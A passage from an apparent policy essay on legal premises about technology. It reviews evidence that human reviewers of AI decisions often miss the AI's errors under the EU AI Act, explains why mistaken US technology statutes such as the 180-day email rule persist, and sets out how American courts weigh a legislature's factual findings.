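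c × e > f × (1 − e).

If the software gets 10 percent of decisions wrong, a reviewer reduces errors only if they are more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. If it gets 2 percent wrong, they have to be more than 49 times as likely. A reviewer who helped when the software was poor can therefore add errors once it improves. This fits the research summarised in In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, which finds that people working with AI rarely do better than the AI alone.

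### Tests with professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this assumption on the kind of people who will act as overseers. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums for five minutes or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

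Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants. About a third of the professionals chose without help, another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the advice could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI turned it into a preference for men and also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants. Even when the AI's overall grades put one applicant well ahead, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, but this small influence over many decisions was enough to change who got the job.

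The data only partly support Gaudeul and colleagues' conclusion that overseers overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. The professionals' stated preferences did predict their choices, but no more strongly with the AI than without it, so human review allowed the existing bias to return without making it worse. The pay scheme also gave participants a reason to follow discriminatory advice, because the generic AI's predictions were more accurate than the fair AI's (about 91 percent against 85). Real employers create similar conflicts, and in follow-up interviews participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's account of the study, accepts that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

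Other experiments have found much heavier reliance. *BiasLab* (2026) describes one in which people chose the candidates favoured by a racially biased AI up to 90 percent of the time, although they chose equally across groups without AI.

Experienced overseers catch more errors than novices, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, recounts an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to read, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong that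 often, so these figures don't predict how many errors would occur in practice, but they do show how often a specialist fails to catch an error when there is one.

A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested doctors who had received training in AI. They diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases. AI-Rx, a health newsletter, reports that these doctors averaged 73.3 percent, against 84.9 percent for those with error-free suggestions. Every doctor had received the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but it did not fully protect them from the errors.

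*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on why people miss an AI's errors. In it, 2,784 Americans checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Participants who had to correct wrong figures as well as flag them accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag them. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, but people who had said they were sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors. An organisation that makes staff justify overriding an AI, but not agreeing with it, is probably also making them more likely to accept its errors.

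These participants were online workers with little at stake, and *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) argues that such experiments often fail to capture what real decision-makers know. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports this. It counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine used online workers. The objection applies less to the radiologists, who were doing something close to their ordinary job.

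### Where review worked

The most encouraging result comes from a randomised trial in lung pathology, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). Pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI. In the first period of the trial, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about 2.5 times as high with AI. At that rate, a pathologist who is right in 80 cases out of 100 without AI would be right in about 91 with it. The pathologists adopted wrong advice, to the patient's detriment, in only 0.2 percent of all readings, but that share would be low for a very accurate AI even if nobody ever questioned its advice.

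*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reported a worse result in the same profession. Experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, the advice moved their estimates across a clinically important threshold 67 times, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong. Under time pressure, they did not abandon correct answers more often, but their estimates were further from the truth.

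The choice of overseer seems to matter. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed incorrect AI advice 3.9 percent of the time, while members of the public did so 9.0 percent of the time. The experiment measured how often people followed bad advice, not whether they noticed problems that the AI failed to mention, and cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their training.

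The evidence on judges comes from real cases. Many American courts give judges an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit a crime if released before trial. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, reports that judges often override the algorithm, and that in a study of 62 judges some did better than its recommendations. The better judges used relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult. The others were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misbehavior.

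Overseers sometimes override a score for reasons other than its accuracy. In Virginia, judges gave young defendants lighter sentences despite their high risk scores, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). The scores may have been accurate, since young people do reoffend more often. A judge can accept that and still think that youth calls for mercy. Measured only by accuracy, the decision would be a failure of oversight, though making such decisions is arguably the judge's job.

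### Awareness, design and accountability

The drafters of Article 14 knew about automation bias and named it in the 2021 proposal, so Walter (2023) was wrong to write, in a policy brief, that the AI Act gave no consideration to human error in supervision. But the Act's remedy is to make overseers aware of the bias, and this has a poor record even among people who had been warned, like the Commission's professionals, or trained, like the doctors in Pakistan. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also doubt that a duty of awareness is enough. They note that the Act puts most of the burden on providers, although over-reliance depends on both the design of the system and the setting in which people use it. A software company can't control, for example, how many cases a bank gives each reviewer.

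Organisations can design human oversight and test whether it works. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for an employer, such as whether the system offers several options instead of one recommendation, and whether more than one person checks each case. Another technique is selective prediction, in which the system gives no answer when its confidence is low. A 2025 paper on clinicians describes the trade-off in its title, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*.

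*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight among several people. In its example, one AI module transcribes job interviews and another scores them, but the transcripts contain more errors for some applicants than for others. A recruiter can ignore a score that looks odd but cannot tell from one interview that the system scores a whole group too low. A second overseer therefore checks results across applicants and can switch the scoring off, and a third watches for unfairness and suggests fixes. Most of the discrimination in the Commission's experiment was of this statistical kind and could not be seen in any single pair of applicants.

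Testing whether reviewers catch errors could be straightforward. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into the X-rals that screeners check, and count how many the screeners find. A bank could test its loan reviewers the same way, using faulty decisions. It would have to repeat the test, because reviewers lose skill when they no longer do the work themselves. The World Economic Forum gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and becomes worse at noticing what a contract has left out. A forthcoming European standard, EN 18229-1, will set out methods for meeting Article 14, according to VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026).

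Others defend oversight on grounds that don't depend on accuracy. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) lists dignity, legitimacy and accountability, and adds that people trust a system more when they know a human is involved. If the reviewer catches nothing, however, that trust is the false security Green described. Accountability is a sounder reason, provided the person who answers for a decision had real power over it. Colorado's right to a review fits this argument well. An applicant refused a loan can produce a payslip the system never saw, and the reviewer considers one disputed case instead of a queue of hundreds.

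### Putting the burden of proof on the institution

The premise that a person overseeing a system will catch its errors is false as a general claim. Green's survey appeared almost three years before the AI Act was adopted, so the Act's premise was wrong from the start rather than outdated later. People can correct some errors if they know something the system doesn't, have time to look, have the power to change the result and face no more work for disagreeing than for agreeing. Legislators can require these conditions, but they can't tell from a hearing whether a particular bank or hospital meets them, or whether meeting them is enough.

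Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm for a decision, it should have to justify using one at all and show with empirical evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Walter reached a similar rule, that human overseers should be used only where they are proven able to prevent harm in the case at hand.

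Green's proposal has weaknesses. Reviewers who perform well in a trial may become less careful after a year, so agencies would have to renew the evidence they gathered before adoption. Small agencies may be unable to afford the experiments. Democratic approval is an odd check on a question of fact, given how easily legislatures have voted for mistaken factual claims. The requirement for evidence is the stronger half of the proposal, and it could also apply to private employers and lenders, though Green wrote about governments. An organisation without such evidence could still employ reviewers and hold them responsible for their decisions, but it would have to defend the error rate of its software as if nobody were checking.

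## Why known errors stay in force

The AI Act adopted the premise about human overseers despite Green's evidence against it. Once a premise is in force, evidence alone can't remove it, because a statute lasts until a legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. A premise is entrenched when it stays in law after people have shown it to be wrong or out of date. AI laws are too young to show how long entrenchment can last, so the best evidence comes from four statutes on older technology that the US Congress passed between 1984 and 1996.

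### Email older than six months

In 1986, an electronic mail message went over the telephone lines to a mail company's computer and stayed there until the subscriber called to retrieve it (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986*, 1986). Companies that stored or processed data often kept copies for about three months in case something went wrong with the system.

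The Stored Communications Act, part of the 1986 law, suited that practice. Investigators need a warrant, which a judge grants only on probable cause, to get a message that an email company has stored for 180 days or less. For an older message they can use a subpoena, which needs no judge, or a court order with a lower standard of proof, provided they notify the customer at some point. The House Judiciary Committee's *Email Privacy Act* (2016) explains that Congress considered messages older than 180 days abandoned because users in 1986 had no room to keep many.

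That was a fair guess in 1986, when six months was about twice as long as companies usually kept their copies. It was out of date by 2004 at the latest, when Google launched Gmail with a free gigabyte of storage and encouraged users to archive their mail instead of deleting it.

Congress also relied on a legal premise. The Supreme Court had held in 1976 that bank customers have no constitutional claim over their bank's records, and the senators feared that the same was true of data held by a computer company. They modelled the new rules on a law about bank records. In their view, even the weaker protection for old messages was more than the Constitution guaranteed.

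In 2010, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee rejected the legal premise in *United States v. Warshak*. Investigators had obtained about 27,000 of Steven Warshak's emails from his provider without a warrant. The court held that people reasonably expect their email to be private, and that the Act was unconstitutional so far as it let the government read email without a warrant. The judges still let prosecutors use the emails because the agents had relied on the statute in good faith. According to the House Judiciary Committee, the Justice Department soon began using warrants for email in all criminal cases and made this its policy in 2013. No other federal appeals court had issued such a ruling by 2016.

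By then almost nobody in Congress defended the 180-day rule. House members had held hearings on it in 2009 and 2010, and the Email Privacy Act, which would have required a warrant regardless of a message's age, had 314 sponsors, more than any other bill in that House. It passed the committee 28 to 0 and the full House 419 to 0 on 27 April 2016. *Email Privacy Act* (2016), the debate as printed in the Congressional Record, shows that even the reformers were careless about the technology. Representative Jared Polis, one of the bill's authors, said that electronic communications "didn't really exist as such" in 1986, and Steve Scalise, the majority whip, said that there had been no email. But the 1986 Senate report has a glossary entry for electronic mail and lists the Electronic Mail Association among the law's supporters.

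In the Senate, the bill's sponsors were Mike Lee, a Republican, and Patrick Leahy, a Democrat who had introduced the original law thirty years earlier. John Cornyn, the second-ranking Republican, proposed an amendment about national security letters. The FBI can use these letters to demand records without a warrant, and they almost always forbid the company to tell its customer. According to Fortune's *Push to Expand FBI Surveillance Power Threatens Email Privacy Bill* (2016), the amendment would have let the FBI use them to learn who had emailed whom and when. The sponsors postponed the committee's vote, and on 9 June Lee withdrew the bill. He said in a statement that the change would "swallow up the protections this bill offers" (Office of Senator Mike Lee, *Email Privacy Bill Delayed By Warrantless Search Amendment*, 2016).

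Lee was not quite right to call the amendment unrelated, because the FBI's power to send these letters to telephone and email companies comes from the same 1986 law. James Comey, then the FBI's director, had described the gap that Cornyn wanted to fill as a typo. So two groups of senators each wanted to fix what they saw as a mistake in that law, and neither fix passed.

The House passed the bill again early in 2017, unanimously (Next TV, *House Passes Email Privacy Act*), and the Senate again did nothing. Richard Salgado, who had testified to the House committee for Google in 2015, was still arguing for the change in March 2026. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) describes the rules as "reflecting antiquated assumptions about technology". Members introduced the bill again that May, and Lee joined the sponsors of the Senate version in June.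 The 180-day rule is now forty years old, and its technical premise has been false for more than half that time.

The rule could stay in force without anyone defending it, because a bill to change it would have to pass a committee and a floor vote in each chamber of Congress and then get the president's signature. A senator can stop a popular bill at any of these points by attaching something its sponsors can't accept.

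### A film about a teenage hacker

In June 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager uses his home computer to break into a military system and nearly starts a nuclear war. Days later he asked a room of officials whether it could really happen. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought, according to MEL Magazine's retelling of the story from Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*. A House subcommittee opened a hearing that year with a clip from the film, according to Now I Know's *How Matthew Broderick Helped Shape American Computer Law*. The 1984 House report on the first federal computer crime bill included a telecommunications company's opinion that the film realistically showed how a personal computer could dial into other machines.

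The company was right on that narrow point, so this is not simply a case of Congress mistaking a film for the facts. A home computer with a modem could dial one number after another until another computer answered, and many systems had passwords that a teenager could guess.

The film misled legislators about who commits computer crime. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Computer Crime* (1986), by an agency that advised Congress on technology until 1995, found that the significance of teenage hackers "has been overblown". Security experts were nearly unanimous that employees with permission to use a system did far more harm than outsiders. The office also found little reliable information on how much computer crime there was. The FBI had been no better informed, as Roberts (1983) noted in a memo about the evidence one of its officials was about to give the House. (The memo's author, John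 Roberts, was then a young White House lawyer and is now chief justice.)

Congress designed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act around break-ins. Representative William Hughes, who sponsored the 1984 version, focused on trespass, meaning access without permission to particular kinds of information, rather than on using a computer to commit fraud. That version covered little more than classified material, financial records and federal computers. The Act's technical premise was that a person either clearly has permission to use a computer or clearly does not. That is true of a stranger who dials in at night, but an employee's permission depends on the employer's rules, and a website visitor's may depend on terms of service the visitor has not read.

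Congress rewrote the Act in 1986 and made it an offence to "exceed authorized access". In 1996 it extended the Act to computers used in interstate commerce, and as the internet spread, that soon covered nearly every computer and telephone in the country. Prosecutors could now argue that breaking a private rule about computer use was a federal crime. In 2008 they convicted Lori Drew, who had helped to torment a 13-year-old girl through a fake MySpace profile, by arguing that the profile broke the site's terms, but the judge threw out the verdict. Appeals courts disagreed. One upheld the conviction of a Social Security employee who had looked up people he knew, and another reversed that of a New York police officer who had done much the same.

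The Supreme Court settled part of the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to search a database for a licence plate, in what turned out to be an FBI sting. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. Six justices held that a person exceeds authorised access only by entering files or folders that are off limits to them, whatever their motive. They wrote that the government's reading of the Act would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". Roberts was among the three who dissented. The majority left open whether a written policy can put a file off limits, or whether only a technical barrier such as a password can.

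It took 35 years from the 1986 rewrite to get that far, even though Congress amended the Act in 1989, 1994, 1996, 2001, 2002 and 2008, widening it each time. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* now lists seven categories of banned conduct and notes that the Act covers more than hacking. Members of Congress introduced a bill to narrow the Act in 2013, after the death of Aaron Swartz, a programmer who faced charges under it for downloading academic articles in bulk, but the bill never reached a vote. Two years later President Obama proposed expanding the Act instead.

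Prosecutors relied on the broad wording, and so did employers, who had been able to sue departing staff under it since 1994. Both groups would have noticed at once if Congress had removed it. A narrower law would have benefited everyone who had ever broken a website's terms of service, but hardly any of them knew they were at risk.

### Machines that dial at random

Telemarketers in the 1980s could buy machines that called numbers at random or in sequence. A machine working in sequence would ring every line in a hospital's block of numbers. In the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, Congress banned using an "automatic telephone dialing system" to call mobile phones and emergency lines without consent, and let people sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller acted wilfully. The Act defined such a system as equipment that can store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential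 number generator" and then dial them.

The drafters had described how one kind of machine worked, and callers moved to another kind. A debt collector with 10,000 late payers already knows whom to call, so it has no use for random numbers. By the early 2000s large callers mostly used predictive dialers, which work through a list and time each call so that somebody picks up just as an agent becomes free. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which applies the Act, acknowledged the change in 2003. It couldn't rewrite the definition, so it interpreted the existing one to include predictive dialers.

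This worked for about fifteen years. Companies relied on the FCC's reading when they bought dialing systems and collected written consent, and lawyers used it to bring class actions, since a million unwanted text messages at $500 each come to $500 million. But the reading covered any equipment that could store numbers and dial them, which would include every smartphone. A federal appeals court rejected the FCC's latest version in 2018, and other appeals courts then split over what the words meant.

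The Supreme Court ended the argument in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). Noah Duguid, who had no Facebook account, kept getting texts warning him that someone had tried to log in to one. Facebook had sent them to a number in its records, which it had not generated at random. All nine justices ruled for Facebook. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that "Duguid's quarrel is with Congress", which had not defined an autodialer as flexibly as he would have liked.

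The 1991 definition of an autodialer is still in force, but eighteen years of agency interpretation no longer applies. A company that texts a million strangers from a purchased list is generally outside the autodialer rule, even though the texts annoy recipients as much as if a machine had picked their numbers at random. Callers must still obey other rules, including the national do-not-call list.

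Another phrase in the same Act has been much easier to apply to new technology. Congress also restricted calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", which describes what the person who answers hears without specifying how the caller produces the voice. The FCC could therefore rule in February 2024 that a voice cloned with AI is artificial without stretching the phrase's meaning.

Broad definitions also cause problems. In 2021, soon after *Duguid*, Florida's legislature restricted sales calls made with any automated system for the "selection or dialing" of numbers. This covered so many ordinary systems that many lawsuits followed, and in 2023 the legislature changed "or" to "and".

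### The study that came too late

The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to send "indecent" material to children online or to display it where they could see it. Congress was already considering the ban when the study often blamed for it came out in June 1995. The study, a bad one by Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University, appeared in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, and *Time* made it into a cover story on "cyberporn".

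The study can't have caused the Senate to adopt the measure. Senator James Exon first proposed the measure in 1994, and the Senate adopted it by 84 votes to 16 on 14 June 1995, before *Time*'s issue dated 3 July. Exon had persuaded colleagues by showing them a binder of pictures printed from the internet. Senator Charles Grassley used the study on the Senate floor on 26 June, but in support of a separate bill of his own. Within weeks, Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak of Vanderbilt University had publicly criticized the study's methods in detail, and *Time* acknowledged the criticism before the end of July. The study may have made the mood more favourable to the measure while the two chambers were negotiating, but it had been discredited for half a year when Congress passed the final text the following February.

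Grassley's use of Rimm's study is still a good example of how a number gets distorted on its way into a debate. Rimm had reported that 83.5 percent of the images in certain Usenet discussion groups were pornographic. Grassley told the Senate that 83.5 percent of 900,000 images on the internet were. Most of the images Rimm studied came from private bulletin boards that sold pornography to adults. *Time* itself had reported that pornographic image files made up about 3 percent of messages on Usenet, and that Usenet made up about 11.5 percent of internet traffic. If messages are taken as a rough measure of traffic, pornographic image files on Usenet made up about a third of one percent of internet traffic (0.03 × 0.115).

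The key premise was that someone who posts material online can find out which readers are children. Congress relied on it in the Act's defences, which let a speaker escape punishment by taking reasonable steps to keep children out, such as asking for a credit card. The American Civil Liberties Union sued on 8 February 1996, the day President Clinton signed the law. Congress had provided for a special panel of three trial judges and a direct appeal to the Supreme Court. The panel heard witnesses explain how the internet worked, and the two sides agreed on most of the facts in a long written statement. The judges found that users seldom came across explicit material by accident, that a speaker in a chat room or newsgroup had no effective way to check a reader's age, and that credit card checks would cost non-commercial sites too much.

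In June 1996 the panel blocked the indecency provisions. The Supreme Court struck them down in *Reno v. ACLU* in June 1997, relying heavily on the panel's findings. The error lasted less than seventeen months from the law's signing to the final judgment.

The judges in *Reno* could do this because the Act restricted speech, so they had to examine Congress's reasons closely. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act's definition raised no such question in *Duguid*, where the justices only had to decide what the words meant. Timing also helped in *Reno*. A court suspended part of the law within a week of its signing, before any company had paid to comply with it or any prosecutor had built a case on it, so only the people who had voted for it had anything to lose.

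### How long a repair takes

A rough calculation shows why the 180-day rule isn't a freak. Let p be the chance that Congress repairs a given error during one two-year term, and E the average number of terms until it does. One term always passes. If the repair fails, which has probability 1 − p, the wait starts again from the beginning. So

E = 1 + (1 − p) × E, which gives E = 1/p.

With p at 10 percent, the average wait is ten terms, or twenty years, but the spread is wide. About half of such errors would be corrected within fourteen years, while 35 percent would last for twenty (0.9^10) and 12 percent for forty (0.9^20). The 180-day rule has lasted 22 years, or eleven terms, since Gmail arrived. An error with a 10 percent chance of repair per term would last that long nearly a third of the time.

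Ten percent is plausible even for a repair that passed the House unanimously, because a bill with a 63 percent chance at each of five steps has only a 10 percent chance of getting through them all (0.63^5). Even at 80 percent a step, the chance is 33 percent, which means an average wait of about six years. The steps aren't independent, since a unanimous House vote should make Senate passage more likely, but in 2016 it wasn't enough to get the bill through the Senate. The political scientist George Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* (2002) that the more actors who must agree to a change, and the further apart their preferences, the fewer changes can replace the existing rule, which in this case is the known error.

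The model holds p constant, but there are good reasons to expect it to fall. Paul Pierson argued in a 2000 article on path dependence in politics that each step along a path makes the path harder to leave, because people invest in the arrangements they have. Companies that bought dialers and collected consent based on the FCC's reading had made such investments, and AI developers who build their reporting around 10^26 operations will have too. If p starts at 10 percent and shrinks by a tenth of its value every term, the chance that nobody ever repairs the error is about 36 percent.

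Some of the resistance comes from those who benefit from the error. The Securities and Exchange Commission investigates fraud but, as a civil agency, cannot get a warrant, so a warrant rule for all email would have closed a route to evidence that the 180-day rule left open. The head of its enforcement division was the first witness listed for the House committee's 2015 hearing. The committee refused to exempt civil agencies, and John Conyers, its senior Democrat, told the House that members had found any such exemption "unworkable, unconstitutional, or both". An agency can want to keep the 180-day rule for the access it gives, whether or not it believes the rule's premise that people abandon their email after six months.

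Workarounds reduce p, the chance of repair in a given term, less obviously, because they relieve the harm that would push Congress to act. After *Warshak*, large email companies began to insist on warrants and the Justice Department made it policy to seek them, so the 180-day rule did much less harm and Congress had much less reason to hurry. If that halved the chance of repair from 10 to 5 percent a term, it doubled the average wait from twenty to forty years. The workaround is also weaker than an amendment, because a department can change its own policy and *Warshak* binds only the federal courts in four states. In *Duguid*, the Supreme Court rejected the FCC's interpretation, which left telephone users with only the protection of the 1991 text.

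Guido Calabresi, a law professor who later became a federal judge, proposed a bolder workaround in *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (1982). Judges would be able to revise an obsolete statute as they revise their own old precedents, and the legislature could overrule them if it disagreed. Congress would then have to act to keep an obsolete rule instead of acting to remove it. The usual objection is the one Sotomayor gave in answer to Duguid, that the choice belongs to Congress even when Congress isn't going to make it.

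When states copy an error from one another, each has to correct its own law. The 10^26 figure is now in three state laws, so three legislatures would have to correct it. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of doing so in every two-year period, the average wait until all three have corrected it is about 36 years, compared with 20 years for a single legislature. Independence is a pessimistic assumption, because states copy corrections too, as New York did when it rewrote its AI law to match California's.

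### When leaving an error alone is reasonable

There are good reasons to make statutes hard to change. People can plan around a stable rule, even a slightly wrong one, and every amendment costs money in legal advice and new software. California's two amendments to its AI Transparency Act were probably improvements, but they wasted the effort of any company that had built the visible-label option to comply with the original text.

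A legislature that can easily correct a law can also easily make it worse. Congress readily amended the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act six times, and the amendments moved the law further and further from computer break-ins. The obstacles that stopped the Email Privacy Act also stopped the wider FBI powers. Later in June 2016 senators tried to attach those powers to a spending bill and fell two votes short of the sixty they needed. If the Senate had been able to act more quickly that month, it might have passed both measures.

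How much weight stability deserves depends on who relies on the error. Hardly any private company has built its practices around the 180-day rule, and the large providers already ask for warrants, so stability is a poor reason to keep it. Stability was a better reason for caution about changing the autodialer definition, because callers had spent years and a good deal of money on compliance.

Whether an error is worth correcting also depends on how long the new rule would stay correct. Suppose an error costs the public $10 million a year and replacing it would cost $50 million once. The correction is worth making if the new rule holds for twenty years, since it saves $200 million, but not if the rule is out of date in three, since it then saves only $30 million. A premise about email storage is like the twenty-year case, because the way people store email changed once and then stayed changed.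 A training-compute threshold is closer to the three-year case, because the amount of computation behind a given capability keeps falling, and a legislature that corrected the number by statute would soon have to do it again.

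## How American courts treat a legislature's facts

Someone harmed by a mistaken premise can go to court instead of waiting for the legislature. A judge can't ignore a properly filed case the way a Senate committee can ignore a bill. But American judges won't strike down a law merely because a sentence in it is false. The challenger has to show that the law conflicts with the Constitution or another higher law, and the truth of the premise matters only as far as it bears on that question.

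How much a legislature's facts matter in court depends on the level of scrutiny, which is how strong a justification the judges demand. Under rational basis review, the test for most business regulation, a law survives if the judges can conceive of facts that would justify it. Intermediate scrutiny, which applies mainly to laws that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its content, requires the government to show that the law serves an important interest and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny, which applies to most laws that single out speech for its content, requires the government to prove that it chose the least restrictive way of serving a compelling interest. If nobody can establish the facts either way, the challenger loses under rational basis review and the government loses under strict scrutiny.

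### Filled milk

The leading case on the weakest test concerned tinned milk. Filled milk is skimmed milk with a cheaper fat, such as coconut oil, added in place of the butterfat. In 1923 Congress banned shipments of it between states and declared in the Act that it was "injurious to the public health" and that its sale was a fraud on the public. Prosecutors charged the Carolene Products Company with shipping a product called Milnut. The company objected, among other things, that Congress had tried to settle a question about its product by declaring the answer.

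Congress had good grounds for its premise by the standards of the day. After hearing testimony from scientists, its committees concluded that butterfat was rich in vitamins that vegetable oils lacked, and that children raised on the substitute became undernourished. They also found that both kinds of milk came in similar packages, and that many customers could not read the labels.

In *United States v. Carolene Products Co.* (1938), the Supreme Court upheld the Filled Milk Act. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone wrote that judges should treat the enacted findings like a committee report, as an explanation of why Congress had acted. The findings did not weaken the company's case, because judges would have presumed supporting facts without them. A challenger could bring evidence against a law, but only to show that no known or reasonably assumed facts supported it. Whether to ban filled milk, restrict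 it or leave it alone was "at least debatable", so the choice belonged to Congress.

A legislature therefore loses little in court by not stating its premises. California's legislators gave no reason for choosing 10^26 operations, and under this test they didn't need one. A developer who challenged the threshold as irrational would have to overcome the evidence that training compute predicts capability fairly well among models of one generation. Pointing to dangerous small models that the threshold misses wouldn't help either, because Stone also wrote that a legislature may attack one abuse and leave another alone.

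Stone left challengers two ways to contest a law's factual basis. He assumed that Congress could not stop a defendant from disproving the facts on which a law depends, however harshly Congress described the banned conduct. He also accepted that a court could strike down a law based on particular facts if someone proved that those facts no longer existed. Justice Hugo Black agreed with the result but refused to join this part of the opinion. In a footnote, Stone added that judges might presume less in a law's favour when it appeared to violate a specific constitutional right. Later courts built much of the system of levels of scrutiny on that footnote.

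### When the facts run out

The rule about facts that no longer hold came from the Supreme Court's *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924). Government workers had crowded into Washington during the First World War, and in 1919 Congress set up a commission to control rents there for two years. It extended the law in 1921 and again in May 1922, when it declared that the emergency still existed. That August the commission cut rents at the Chastleton apartment house. The building's new owners sued, arguing that the emergency was over.

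Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that judges owe respect to a legislature's declaration about present facts but need not accept "an obvious mistake", and that a declaration about the future "can be no more than prophecy". A law that depends on an emergency may therefore stop operating when the emergency ends, even if it was valid when passed. Holmes thought it common knowledge that the emergency in Washington had ended by 1924, but the owners' case depended on conditions in 1922, so he sent it back for a trial court to gather evidence. Justice Louis Brandeis would have avoided the question because the commission had failed to notify the right parties, which made its order void.

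Half a century later a judge applied Holmes's rule to filled milk. The Supreme Court had upheld the Filled Milk Act a second time in 1944. By then the company was adding vitamins to its milk, which met the health objection, but the justices accepted that shoppers could still mistake the product for real milk. The company kept selling it, but only within the states where it was made, and in 1950 renamed itself Milnot after the product. It eventually sued the government in the Illinois federal court where prosecutors had first charged it.

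In *Milnot Company v. Richardson* (1972), Judge Robert Morgan of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Illinois let the company reopen a question it had lost twice in the Supreme Court, because the facts had changed. Shops across the country now sold imitation milk and non-dairy creamers. Some contained skimmed milk and vegetable oil, as Milnot did, while others contained sodium caseinate, a powder made from skimmed milk. At least six of these products looked almost exactly like milk or evaporated milk, and companies could ship them anywhere. Morgan reasoned that shoppers were at least as likely to confuse these legal products with milk as they were to confuse Milnot with it, so no rational ground remained for banning Milnot alone. He also remarked that when Congress passed the Act, hardly anyone knew of the dangers of cholesterol in animal fat, which undercut the old claim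 that butterfat was the healthy choice.

The case shows that a judge can reject an outdated premise even under the weakest test, but Milnot had advantages that few challengers will have. Both sides agreed on the facts, so Morgan never had to choose between experts. The company had also survived for 28 years after its last defeat and still wanted to sell the product. Morgan held the Act unconstitutional only "as applied" to Milnot, which freed one company's product 49 years after Congress had banned it and left the Act in the statute book.

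The Supreme Court went much further in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), on a far more disputed record. Under the Voting Rights Act of 1965, some states and counties needed federal approval before changing their voting rules. The formula for choosing them covered places that had used a literacy test or similar device and where fewer than half of voting-age residents had registered or voted in 1964, 1968 or 1972. In 2006 Congress compiled a record of more than 15,000 pages and renewed the system for 25 years, but it kept the old formula. Five justices struck the formula down. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress had relied on forty-year-old facts with no logical relation to the present. In Mississippi, for example, black registration had risen from 6.7 percent in 1965 to 76.1 percent in 2004, above the white rate.

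Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, replied that the law had produced much of that improvement, and compared the decision to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet. She also cited a study showing that the formula still covered the right places. The covered areas had less than a quarter of the country's population but accounted for 56 percent of successful lawsuits over racial discrimination in voting since 1982.

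Roberts looked at the age of the data in the formula, and Ginsburg at whether the formula still identified the places with the problem. Both questions apply to a compute threshold. Legislators took the 10^26 figure from 2023, but a court that asked only about its age would miss the more important question of whether the models above it are still the ones the law should cover. Ginsburg's test addresses that question better, though her evidence came from a period when the law was in force, so nobody could observe how the covered areas would have behaved without it.

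Roberts invited Congress to write a new formula based on current conditions, but Congress has not done so, and the approval system has applied to almost nothing since. A court can strike down a provision that rests on an outdated premise, but only the legislature can write a replacement, which has to get through the same committees and votes that kept the old provision in place.

### Reasonable inferences from substantial evidence

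The test for laws that burden speech indirectly comes from a dispute about cable television. In 1992 Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations because it predicted that they would otherwise drop many of these stations and that free television would suffer. The companies argued that the law interfered with their right to choose what to transmit.
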